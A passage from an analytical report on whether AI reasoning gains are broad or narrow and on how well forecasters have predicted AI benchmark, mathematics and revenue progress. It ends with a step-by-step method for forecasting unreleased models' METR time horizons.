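| One broad ability | Improves about as fast as other tasks | Improves about as fast as other tasks |
| Many trained skills | Lags until developers train on something similar | Lags until developers train on something similar |
| Checkable answers | Improves quickly | Lags |

Companies keep most of their training tasks secret, so outsiders can rarely be sure that a task is new in this sense. A mixture of these readings also fits the evidence better than any one of them.

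### Scores that rise together

The usual evidence for a broad ability is that scores on different benchmarks are correlated across models. A model that beats another on science questions usually beats it on programming too. Ruan and colleagues and Epoch AI each found that a single number per model captures most of the variation in scores.

Correlations between skills across models are weaker evidence of general gains than they appear, because training each skill separately would produce the same pattern. The models in these studies range from small, early ones to large, recent ones. Among schoolchildren of all ages, those with bigger feet spell better, because older children have bigger feet and more schooling. Later models likewise had more compute, data and practice at every popular skill.

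Comparing models at about the same level removes most of this effect, and a single number then predicts performance less well. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's index, but they finished 17 percentage points apart when Epoch AI tried both on its own staff's work in November 2026. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for tests of philosophical and strategic argument. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many outside benchmarks, but not on these tests. A single number is enough to tell a 2023 model from a 2026 one, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two current models will do better at a particular job.

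### From puzzles to open problems

In 2024, people who doubted that models could reason pointed to tests such as GSM-Symbolic and ARC-AGI. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made GSM-Symbolic by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K questions. Models scored lower on the changed questions, which suggested that they had partly memorised the originals. Models also did badly on ARC-AGI, whose visual puzzles each follow a rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples.

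*LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) describes how quickly this evidence weakened. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 21% on ARC-AGI, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. On blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, o1-preview scored 97.8%, up from a previous best of 57.6%. On a disguised version with the same logic but different words, it scored 52.8%, while earlier models had scored less than 5%. A fully general reasoner would do equally well on both versions, so the 45-point gap shows that o1-preview's performance still depended heavily on wording.

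These results are now out of date. Epoch AI's formula predicts a score of about 96% on ARC-AGI for a model ten ECI points above GPT-5, and at their usual rate of improvement, the best models should have passed that ECI level in early 2026. GSM-Symbolic consists of school arithmetic, so it is of little use for assessing models that prove open conjectures.

An open problem is a much better test, because a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, early December 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

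The successes also come from more than one narrow technique. Counterexamples, which a computer might be expected to be best at finding, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Some of the proofs contain new ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

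This rules out the narrowest version of the trained-skills reading, in which models can only repeat kinds of solution they have practised. It doesn't show that the ability extends beyond mathematics, where solutions are unusually easy to check. A program such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof, so a developer can let a model try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, which isn't possible with a business strategy.

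### A checkable task that didn't speed up

Progress on WeirdML did not speed up when reasoning models arrived, which suggests that checkable answers are not enough for reasoning models to speed up progress. Its tasks require models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and a program scores the code by how accurately it classifies test examples. Epoch AI built an index from these scores, adjusting for guessing and for the highest score possible on each task, and found that a single straight line fitted the trend over time best.

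Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on tasks that limit attempts and tools as tightly as WeirdML does. This explanation is closer to the trained-skills reading. If it is right, a task with an easily checked answer can still miss the fastest gains because developers are training for something else. The evidence is thin, though, because Epoch AI had few scores from before reasoning models.

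### Tasks that need judgment

METR has repeatedly found a gap between checkable work and judgment. According to its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They do significantly worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR (2026) reviewed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks".

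In November, Kinniment and colleagues added some judgment tasks to METR's regular tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, but that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably lower than usefulness to METR. So models improved noticeably in a year at a task with no answer key.

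It is much harder to say how fast they improved. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR has only a few tasks of this kind. The human times for its new tasks are also mostly estimates. Grades such as "borderline" and "clearly below" show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

In another of the November tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset, which was one of five tasks METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September. LMCA, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), pairs short arguments with objections, which experts rate for clarity, correctness, strength and how central a point they attack. A model rates the same objections, and its score depends on how closely it matches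 the experts. The dataset uses objections because experts often agree on whether an objection is good, even on questions where nobody can mark an answer right or wrong, such as whether people have free will.

One of the arguments is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. An objection in the dataset is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave this objection a strength of 0 to 0.1 out of 1, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better objection, which the experts rated at 1, is that the second premise introduces the moral claim, because anyone who accepts that all her beliefs are true must accept that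 people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

Cooper and colleagues found that generally stronger models did better at this, as we would expect if they drew on a broad ability. But letting models think before answering typically didn't help, whereas Ord attributed most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain in competition mathematics to longer reasoning. This suggests that models had learned to use extra thinking well on the problems they trained on, but not on the ones Cooper and colleagues tested. Opus 4 reached its verdict on Aunt Dahlia without much thought. Including solved examples in the prompt made models reason more thoroughly and avoid some such mistakes.

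These were models from 2025, and the scores have since gone up. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines three tests:

- An enlarged LMCA, with 1,461 objections to 560 arguments, makes up 60% of the index.
- ACCoRD, at 20%, checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, it shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than it gives A when another copy of the same model answers the second question.
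- DTBench, also at 20%, has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model deals with copies of itself.

Experts don't agree perfectly, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 85 on LMCA. That puts the ceiling for the whole index at

$$0.6 \times 85 + 0.2 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 100 = 91$$

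In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on LMCA. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect scores to start nearing the maximum by about August 2027.

This is the best evidence against a strict version of the checkable-answers reading, since most of the index is questions without verifiable answers. Scores within the index don't track how checkable the answers are either. Claude Fable 5 got 98% on the multiple-choice questions, as that reading would predict, but models remain well below the maximum score on consistency, which a program can check easily.

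Some of the rise may not reflect better judgment. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long objections they wrote themselves are almost always strong, while those written by models are disproportionately weak. A model could therefore do well on LMCA partly by recognising whether a person or a model wrote an objection.

### Real work

Even benchmarks that test judgment don't directly measure performance at real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

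A model can average 82% without a single complete success if it does most of each job well but leaves a flaw that an employer wouldn't accept. METR judged that no evaluation design was useful, but the designs may reflect similar partial progress. If so, success on such tasks could rise quite suddenly.

Most of the weaknesses that Epoch AI describes are failures of judgment. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a particular problem for training, because models that can't recognise better work are poor at judging what to reward.

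The reuse of old ideas in research reports is hard to reconcile with a proof that uses a new construction. Part of the explanation may be that in mathematics, checking can show that an old idea fails, so the model has to try another, whereas a program can't detect that a research report is dull. Computation may also explain some of the difference, if companies use far more of it on a famous conjecture than Epoch AI used on a report.

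### What separates the easy tasks from the hard ones?

Reasoning gains are plausibly larger on tasks whose answers can be checked, but attempts to define the boundary precisely have had little success. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on various properties, then compared the grades with how difficult the tasks were for models. It concludes that simple, measurable properties don't describe the uneven pattern of performance well. This is only weak evidence against the importance of checkability, because METR's tasks have to be scorable and so don't vary much in how checkable they are.

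In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Code is usually easier to test than most office work, so something besides the difficulty of checking results must make the serving tasks hard.

Training on similar tasks could make gains in reasoning look more general than they are. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of its tasks, and that most of those lasting between one and a half and three and a half hours are cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning engineering. A company could inflate its time horizon by generating similar tasks, or buying them from a contractor, and training on them, though this isn't evidence that any company has done so. The model would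 really improve at those tasks, but the improvement would carry over to other work less than METR's chart implies.

### Do the tests follow the models?

Benchmark writers know roughly what current models can do, and they aim for tasks that the best models fail now but may soon pass. An index built from such tests may partly reflect which tasks they choose. In an invented example, suppose models A and B both score 60% on language tests, but on mathematics A scores 60% and B scores 80%. B's average lead is 10 points if half the tests are mathematics and 15 points if three-quarters are, though neither model has changed.

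Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 might come from the benchmarks used to measure it. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the things they were best at. The newer benchmarks also separate models more sharply, with slopes in the ECI about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older ones.

The index is partly protected against this because the fit accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, so adding harder tests doesn't by itself raise any model's rating. But distinguishing a steeper benchmark from a faster-improving model requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. And because the index gives each model only one number, it can't separate a broad gain from a gain in whatever most of the new tests measure.

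METR's time horizon sped up at about the same time, but this may not be independent confirmation, because METR took its shortest tasks from one collection and most of the longer ones from another. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up as models moved from one collection to the other. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a gentle slope, showed no acceleration. That result fits this objection and Epoch AI's explanation about training equally well.

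The objection is strongest against precise claims about pace. It can't explain the overall improvement, because newer models beat older ones on most of the tests they share. Nobody chose the most-discussed open problems in mathematics with AI in mind, so benchmark design can't explain why solutions to them rose from a record of four in a year to 32 in six months. That evidence covers only one subject, however.

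Epoch AI's staff tasks also come from a real job, but one round of results can't show a trend. OpenAI's records do show one, with its agents completing an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that employees gave them in October 2026, up from 23% in March. That is fast progress on work nobody designed as a test. However, the employees choose which tasks to hand over, knowing what the models can do.

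## How accurate have forecasts of new models been?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated language models since 2021, especially in mathematics. The main exceptions are company leaders, who tend to expect advances too soon, and some researchers who thought 2025 might bring much faster progress than it did.

### Guesses about GPT-4

In 2020 nostalgebraist called the GPT-3 report a "disappointing paper", and explained why in a longer essay, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling with scale and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities, but questioned how much extra compute it would take to make a model noticeably smarter. On most standard language tasks, GPT-3 given a few solved examples did only about as well as BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. nostalgebraist concluded that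 scale mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, and predicted that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities and that "little will come of it".

The essay's forecast about reasoning was badly wrong, although much of the later progress came from reasoning training, which the essay didn't consider. Its argument that prompting can underestimate a model still holds, because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text plausibly, even if that means making mistakes, rather than to give its best answer.

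After ChatGPT's release but before GPT-4's, nostalgebraist predicted in *GPT-4 prediction* that GPT-4 wouldn't be very useful. The post also pointed out that nobody could foresee the order in which abilities appear. For example, GPT-3 had become a skilled translator at a smaller scale than it needed for fairly simple arithmetic.

On LessWrong, people predicted what GPT-4 would be unable to do. One commenter in *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* said they would be surprised if GPT-4 could multiply five- or six-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy. Another, in *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* from August 2022, was about 90% confident that it would play an unfamiliar board game worse than an average human beginner.

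Both forecasts are hard to score. The first leaves open whether the model may use a calculator, and to test the second, someone would have to invent a game as complex as chess and recruit beginners. Benchmark forecasts are narrower but easier to score, because developers usually publish the results.

### The MATH and MMLU contest

In summer 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Entrants predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025.

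| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters had expected a MATH score of about 52% in 2025, so progress was three years ahead of their expectations. But Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on the day of the deadline, and the previous best was only about 7%. If the deadline had been a day earlier, their forecast for it would have been slightly too high.

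Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the contestants, and in July 2022 he registered new forecasts for June 2023. These were much more accurate, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. The actual result on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the result on MMLU was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU, with a median of around 72.5% when Steinhardt made his forecast. One participant partly blamed Hypermind's site, which had limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express.

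### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts about AI, climate technology and several catastrophic risks. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of forecasting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have since been settled.

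Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts gave the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. The biggest surprise was the Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

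Across all 38 questions, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. As with AI, they expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but their climate forecasts were less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. People who work on a technology may simply expect more progress from it, which happened to make the experts' AI forecasts more accurate.

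Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Members of the public did far worse than either group.

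### The recent record

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what company leaders predicted. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared such forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

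The table combines his figures, the panel's, and those in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which scores forecasts from a survey by the website AI Digest. The experts' FrontierMath forecast comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | When AI solves an open mathematics problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 | September 2026 |
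| Around the start of 2025 | 421 AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| 2025 | Experts | FrontierMath, 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| August 2025 | Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2025 | Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| November to December 2025 | LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, reached almost at once |
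| April to May 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters and public | METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

All the group forecasts are medians. Not every forecast in the table failed. On FrontierMath, the AI Digest respondents were almost exactly right about the end of 2025, while Todd, forecasting months later, gave a lower figure for a date a year later. Most of the respondents followed AI closely, and half expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. But that half forecast no better than the rest, so a belief in fast progress doesn't explain the group's accuracy.

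The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts underestimated progress on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. They expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% only by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the section had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had each solved at most one, though together they had solved three. The forecast was still too low, but a few problems make a large difference to the score on such a short test.

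The time-horizon forecast was overtaken almost as quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR added a preview of Claude Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, and the figure rose to 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd's forecast of six hours for the end of the year still looks roughly on track.

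Superforecasters may no longer be the more cautious group. In the same survey, they expected an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by 2028, while experts expected it by 2030 and the public by 2037.

### Mathematics

The largest miss in the table is the median researcher's date of 2054. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The forecast, made less than two years earlier, was therefore about 28 years too late.

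Later forecasts were closer but still low. In August and September 2025, the median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

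A forecast's score also depends on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) shows a median of December 2035 from only 17 forecasters. It requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so a forecaster could correctly predict when an AI would find a proof and still lose points because the journal was slow to publish it.

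People also disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (October 2025) reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

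### Forecasts that were too fast

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought very fast progress that year was plausible, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days over the following two years.

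That correction went too far. If the horizon had doubled every 170 days from GPT-5 onwards, it would have reached 15 to 16 hours by late November 2026. By then, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above his expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again.

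*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted in detail how AI research would become automated during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared the pace of events with its predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). OpenAI's valuation, for example, took about six months to reach $500 billion instead of two, about a third of the predicted pace. In February 2026 they estimated the overall pace at about 65% of that predicted, giving each category of prediction equal weight. Giving each individual prediction equal weight raises the February figure to 75%. In July 2026 they raised their overall estimate to about 75%.

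Events have moved at about three-quarters of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, which still makes it one of the better forecasts of the period. The date of full automation has been harder to forecast. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) was revised in May 2025, moving one author's dates somewhat later. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported dates only slightly earlier than before. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given such a large effect from AI less than a 4% chance. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. But METR's estimate is itself uncertain, so the model may have been less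 wrong than it looks.

Company leaders' forecasts score worse if late counts as wrong. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the tracker AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and marked only one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The predictions it marked wrong include those by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. The tracker picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average. Todd judges the leaders less harshly because he considers how late they were. He thinks that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18.

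The same person can overestimate progress in one forecast and underestimate it, or get it right, in another. In April 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that AI would replace most programmers within a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*. That didn't happen, but Todd credits Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

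A prominent forecast by Anthropic can soon be checked. In March 2025, the company told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes.

### Revenue and the economy

Even people who expected rapid progress underestimated AI companies' revenue. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct one, about $6.4 billion. Many of them used growth rates of up to threefold, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

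Revenue forecasts continued to be too low in 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of the year, but they passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

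Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he reports that none have appeared. This is weak evidence of skill, since national output rarely changes much in a year or two. The AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

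### Recurring errors

Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether it would stay fast, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a reasonable hedge, but the faster trend continued. Greenblatt's 170-day doubling time was a similar compromise between the 135 days he had measured for 2025 and the longer doubling times of earlier years.

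His other mistake was to treat equal percentage-point gains as equal progress. The logistic scale avoids this. He now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. This rule works only while scores are low.

The choice of benchmarks makes both mistakes worse. A forecasting contest needs a question that will stay open for years, so organisers favour tests that models currently fail. Scores on these tests are often just below the steep part of the curve. The best MATH score was 6.9% when Steinhardt's contest began, and the best FrontierMath score was 2% in late 2024, before o3. By the time anyone scores the forecasts, the benchmark may be nearly saturated, with little left for the best models to gain.

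SWE-bench Verified had already passed this stage. Its best score was about 72% once o3 was announced, and the AI Digest respondents expected it to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 80.9%. *AI 2027* also overestimated the score, forecasting 85% by mid-2025 when the actual figure was 74.5%. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks where the starting score was 35%, the AI Digest respondents' forecast was 20 points too low. Some of them had assumed that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking.

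### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and if about 90% of results fall inside their 90% ranges. Calibration alone isn't enough, because someone can achieve it by giving every question the same average probability. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that separate what happens from what doesn't. For yes-or-no questions it is

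$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the score is

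$$\frac{(0.60-1)^2 + (0.30-1)^2 + (0.65-1)^2}{3} = \frac{0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225}{3} \approx 0.26$$

This is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Someone who said 90% all three times would have scored 0.01. But all three answers could have come from one belief, that OpenAI's next models would be much stronger, so the excellent score might reflect a single good guess.

Brier scores are comparable only when the forecasts are on the same questions. The forecasting blog Entropic Thoughts describes a contest in which both the blog's author and the other entrants scored about 0.07, largely because the questions were easier. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compares the Brier scores of AI models and people on 464 Metaculus questions. The models seemed to beat the crowd but did clearly worse than a group of experts.

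### Why many misses may count as one

In Steinhardt's contest, two of the first four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If misses were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of four about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both measure language models, so a better model tends to raise both scores. If the forecasts for these two always missed together, the chance would be about 11%, and the contest would be much weaker evidence of overconfidence.

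The same caution applies to the record since 2024. Reasoning training raised scores in mathematics, programming and METR's tasks at about the same time, so anyone who underestimated it would have been wrong about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons. Several of the forecasts in the table also come from overlapping groups answering similar questions. Many such errors could therefore come from one wrong assumption.

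It would therefore be a mistake to raise every new forecast on the assumption that AI always beats them. A forecaster who did so after the MATH results of 2022 could have overestimated progress in early 2025, as Greenblatt did. Lowering forecasts because of the 2025 results would then have led them to underestimate progress in 2026.

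## How do you forecast a model that has not been released?

A forecaster can predict an unreleased model by extending the trend of the best earlier models, then allowing for the ways in which such forecasts have gone wrong. The procedure has nine steps:

1. Fix the model, date, metric, inference budget and the rule for deciding the outcome.
2. Find out whether the model is still untrained or already in use inside its developer.
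3. Collect clues such as compute, size, price, training dates and official statements, and grade their reliability.
4. Extend a general scale of ability at two or more speeds.
5. Adjust for an unusual scale-up or a new method, without counting it twice.
6. Convert the result into scores.
7. Widen the range to match past errors.
8. Give a capability jump its own probability.
9. Record the forecast, update it and score it.

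On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict, from that date, the best horizon six months later. Under the assumptions labelled at each step, the median forecast is about 83 hours, with an 80% interval from about 35 to 240 hours.

### Fixing the question

The same model can get very different scores depending on how testers run it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools. The best public set-up known to use the same model solved 62.2%. A forecast that doesn't name the set-up can therefore be off by about 29 points, even if the forecaster is right about the model.

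A model's name isn't enough to identify it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released a different model under the same name in April 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the December version used about 100 times as much compute on the ARC-AGI puzzles as the April one, which would have made it too expensive to sell.

The choice of model also matters when comparing benchmarks with real work. Naam calculated that the best model in September 2026 should have been able to complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success, which is 133 times as long as OpenAI's own estimate from its internal work. When he matched the models on both sides of the comparison, the ratio fell to 33.

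The rule for deciding a forecast's outcome has to allow for late, missing and corrected measurements. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, sometimes publishes much later, and skips some releases. It lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models with no time horizon. In March 2026 it corrected a calculation error that had affected its measurements.

In the worked example, the forecaster could predict the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have published by 31 August 2027 for any model publicly released by 20 May 2027. The figure must come from the tasks METR used in November 2026, under its usual token limits. If METR has moved to new tasks, the forecaster can still use the result, provided METR has also remeasured the 27-hour model on them. METR may run out of tasks that are hard enough, so the forecast is conditional on METR publishing a usable figure.

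### How far ahead are internal models?

Forecasting an untrained model means guessing its compute, training method and release date. Once its developer is using the model internally, the first two are settled, even if outsiders don't know them. The main remaining questions are how good the model is and when it will be released.

METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores gives one estimate of the lead that internal models have over public ones. dprkay noticed that two internal models on it, labelled Model 2 and Model 3 Early, share dates with public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, the lead is

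$$\frac{1.65}{29} \approx 0.057 \text{ years}$$

or about three weeks.

Release lags suggest a longer lead. METR identifies Model 3 Early as a snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2. It wrote its observations about the snapshot on 23 September and published them nearly seven weeks later, on 9 November. If Anthropic released the model around 9 November, the snapshot existed at least that long before the public could use the model. OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before it released a different model under the same name.

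Three weeks is probably too short for the strongest internal models. The two pairs on the chart compare internal models with public ones of the same date, but dprkay doesn't pair Model 4, a high-scoring internal model also on the chart. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so differences between its strongest models are hard to measure. The chart also covers only one company.

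A reasonable working assumption is that the best internal models are two months ahead of public ones. If public models reach a horizon of 27 hours and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best internal models would be at about 40 hours. A three-week lead would give 31 hours, and a four-month lead would give 58.

A forecast of public models doesn't need an adjustment for internal models' lead over public ones, because METR's trend uses release dates and so already includes the usual delay between training and release. The lead matters for a forecast of the best model inside any company. A two-month lead would raise the median forecast for May 2027 from 83 hours to about 120. If developers start holding models back for longer, public models will fall behind the trend even if research hasn't slowed.

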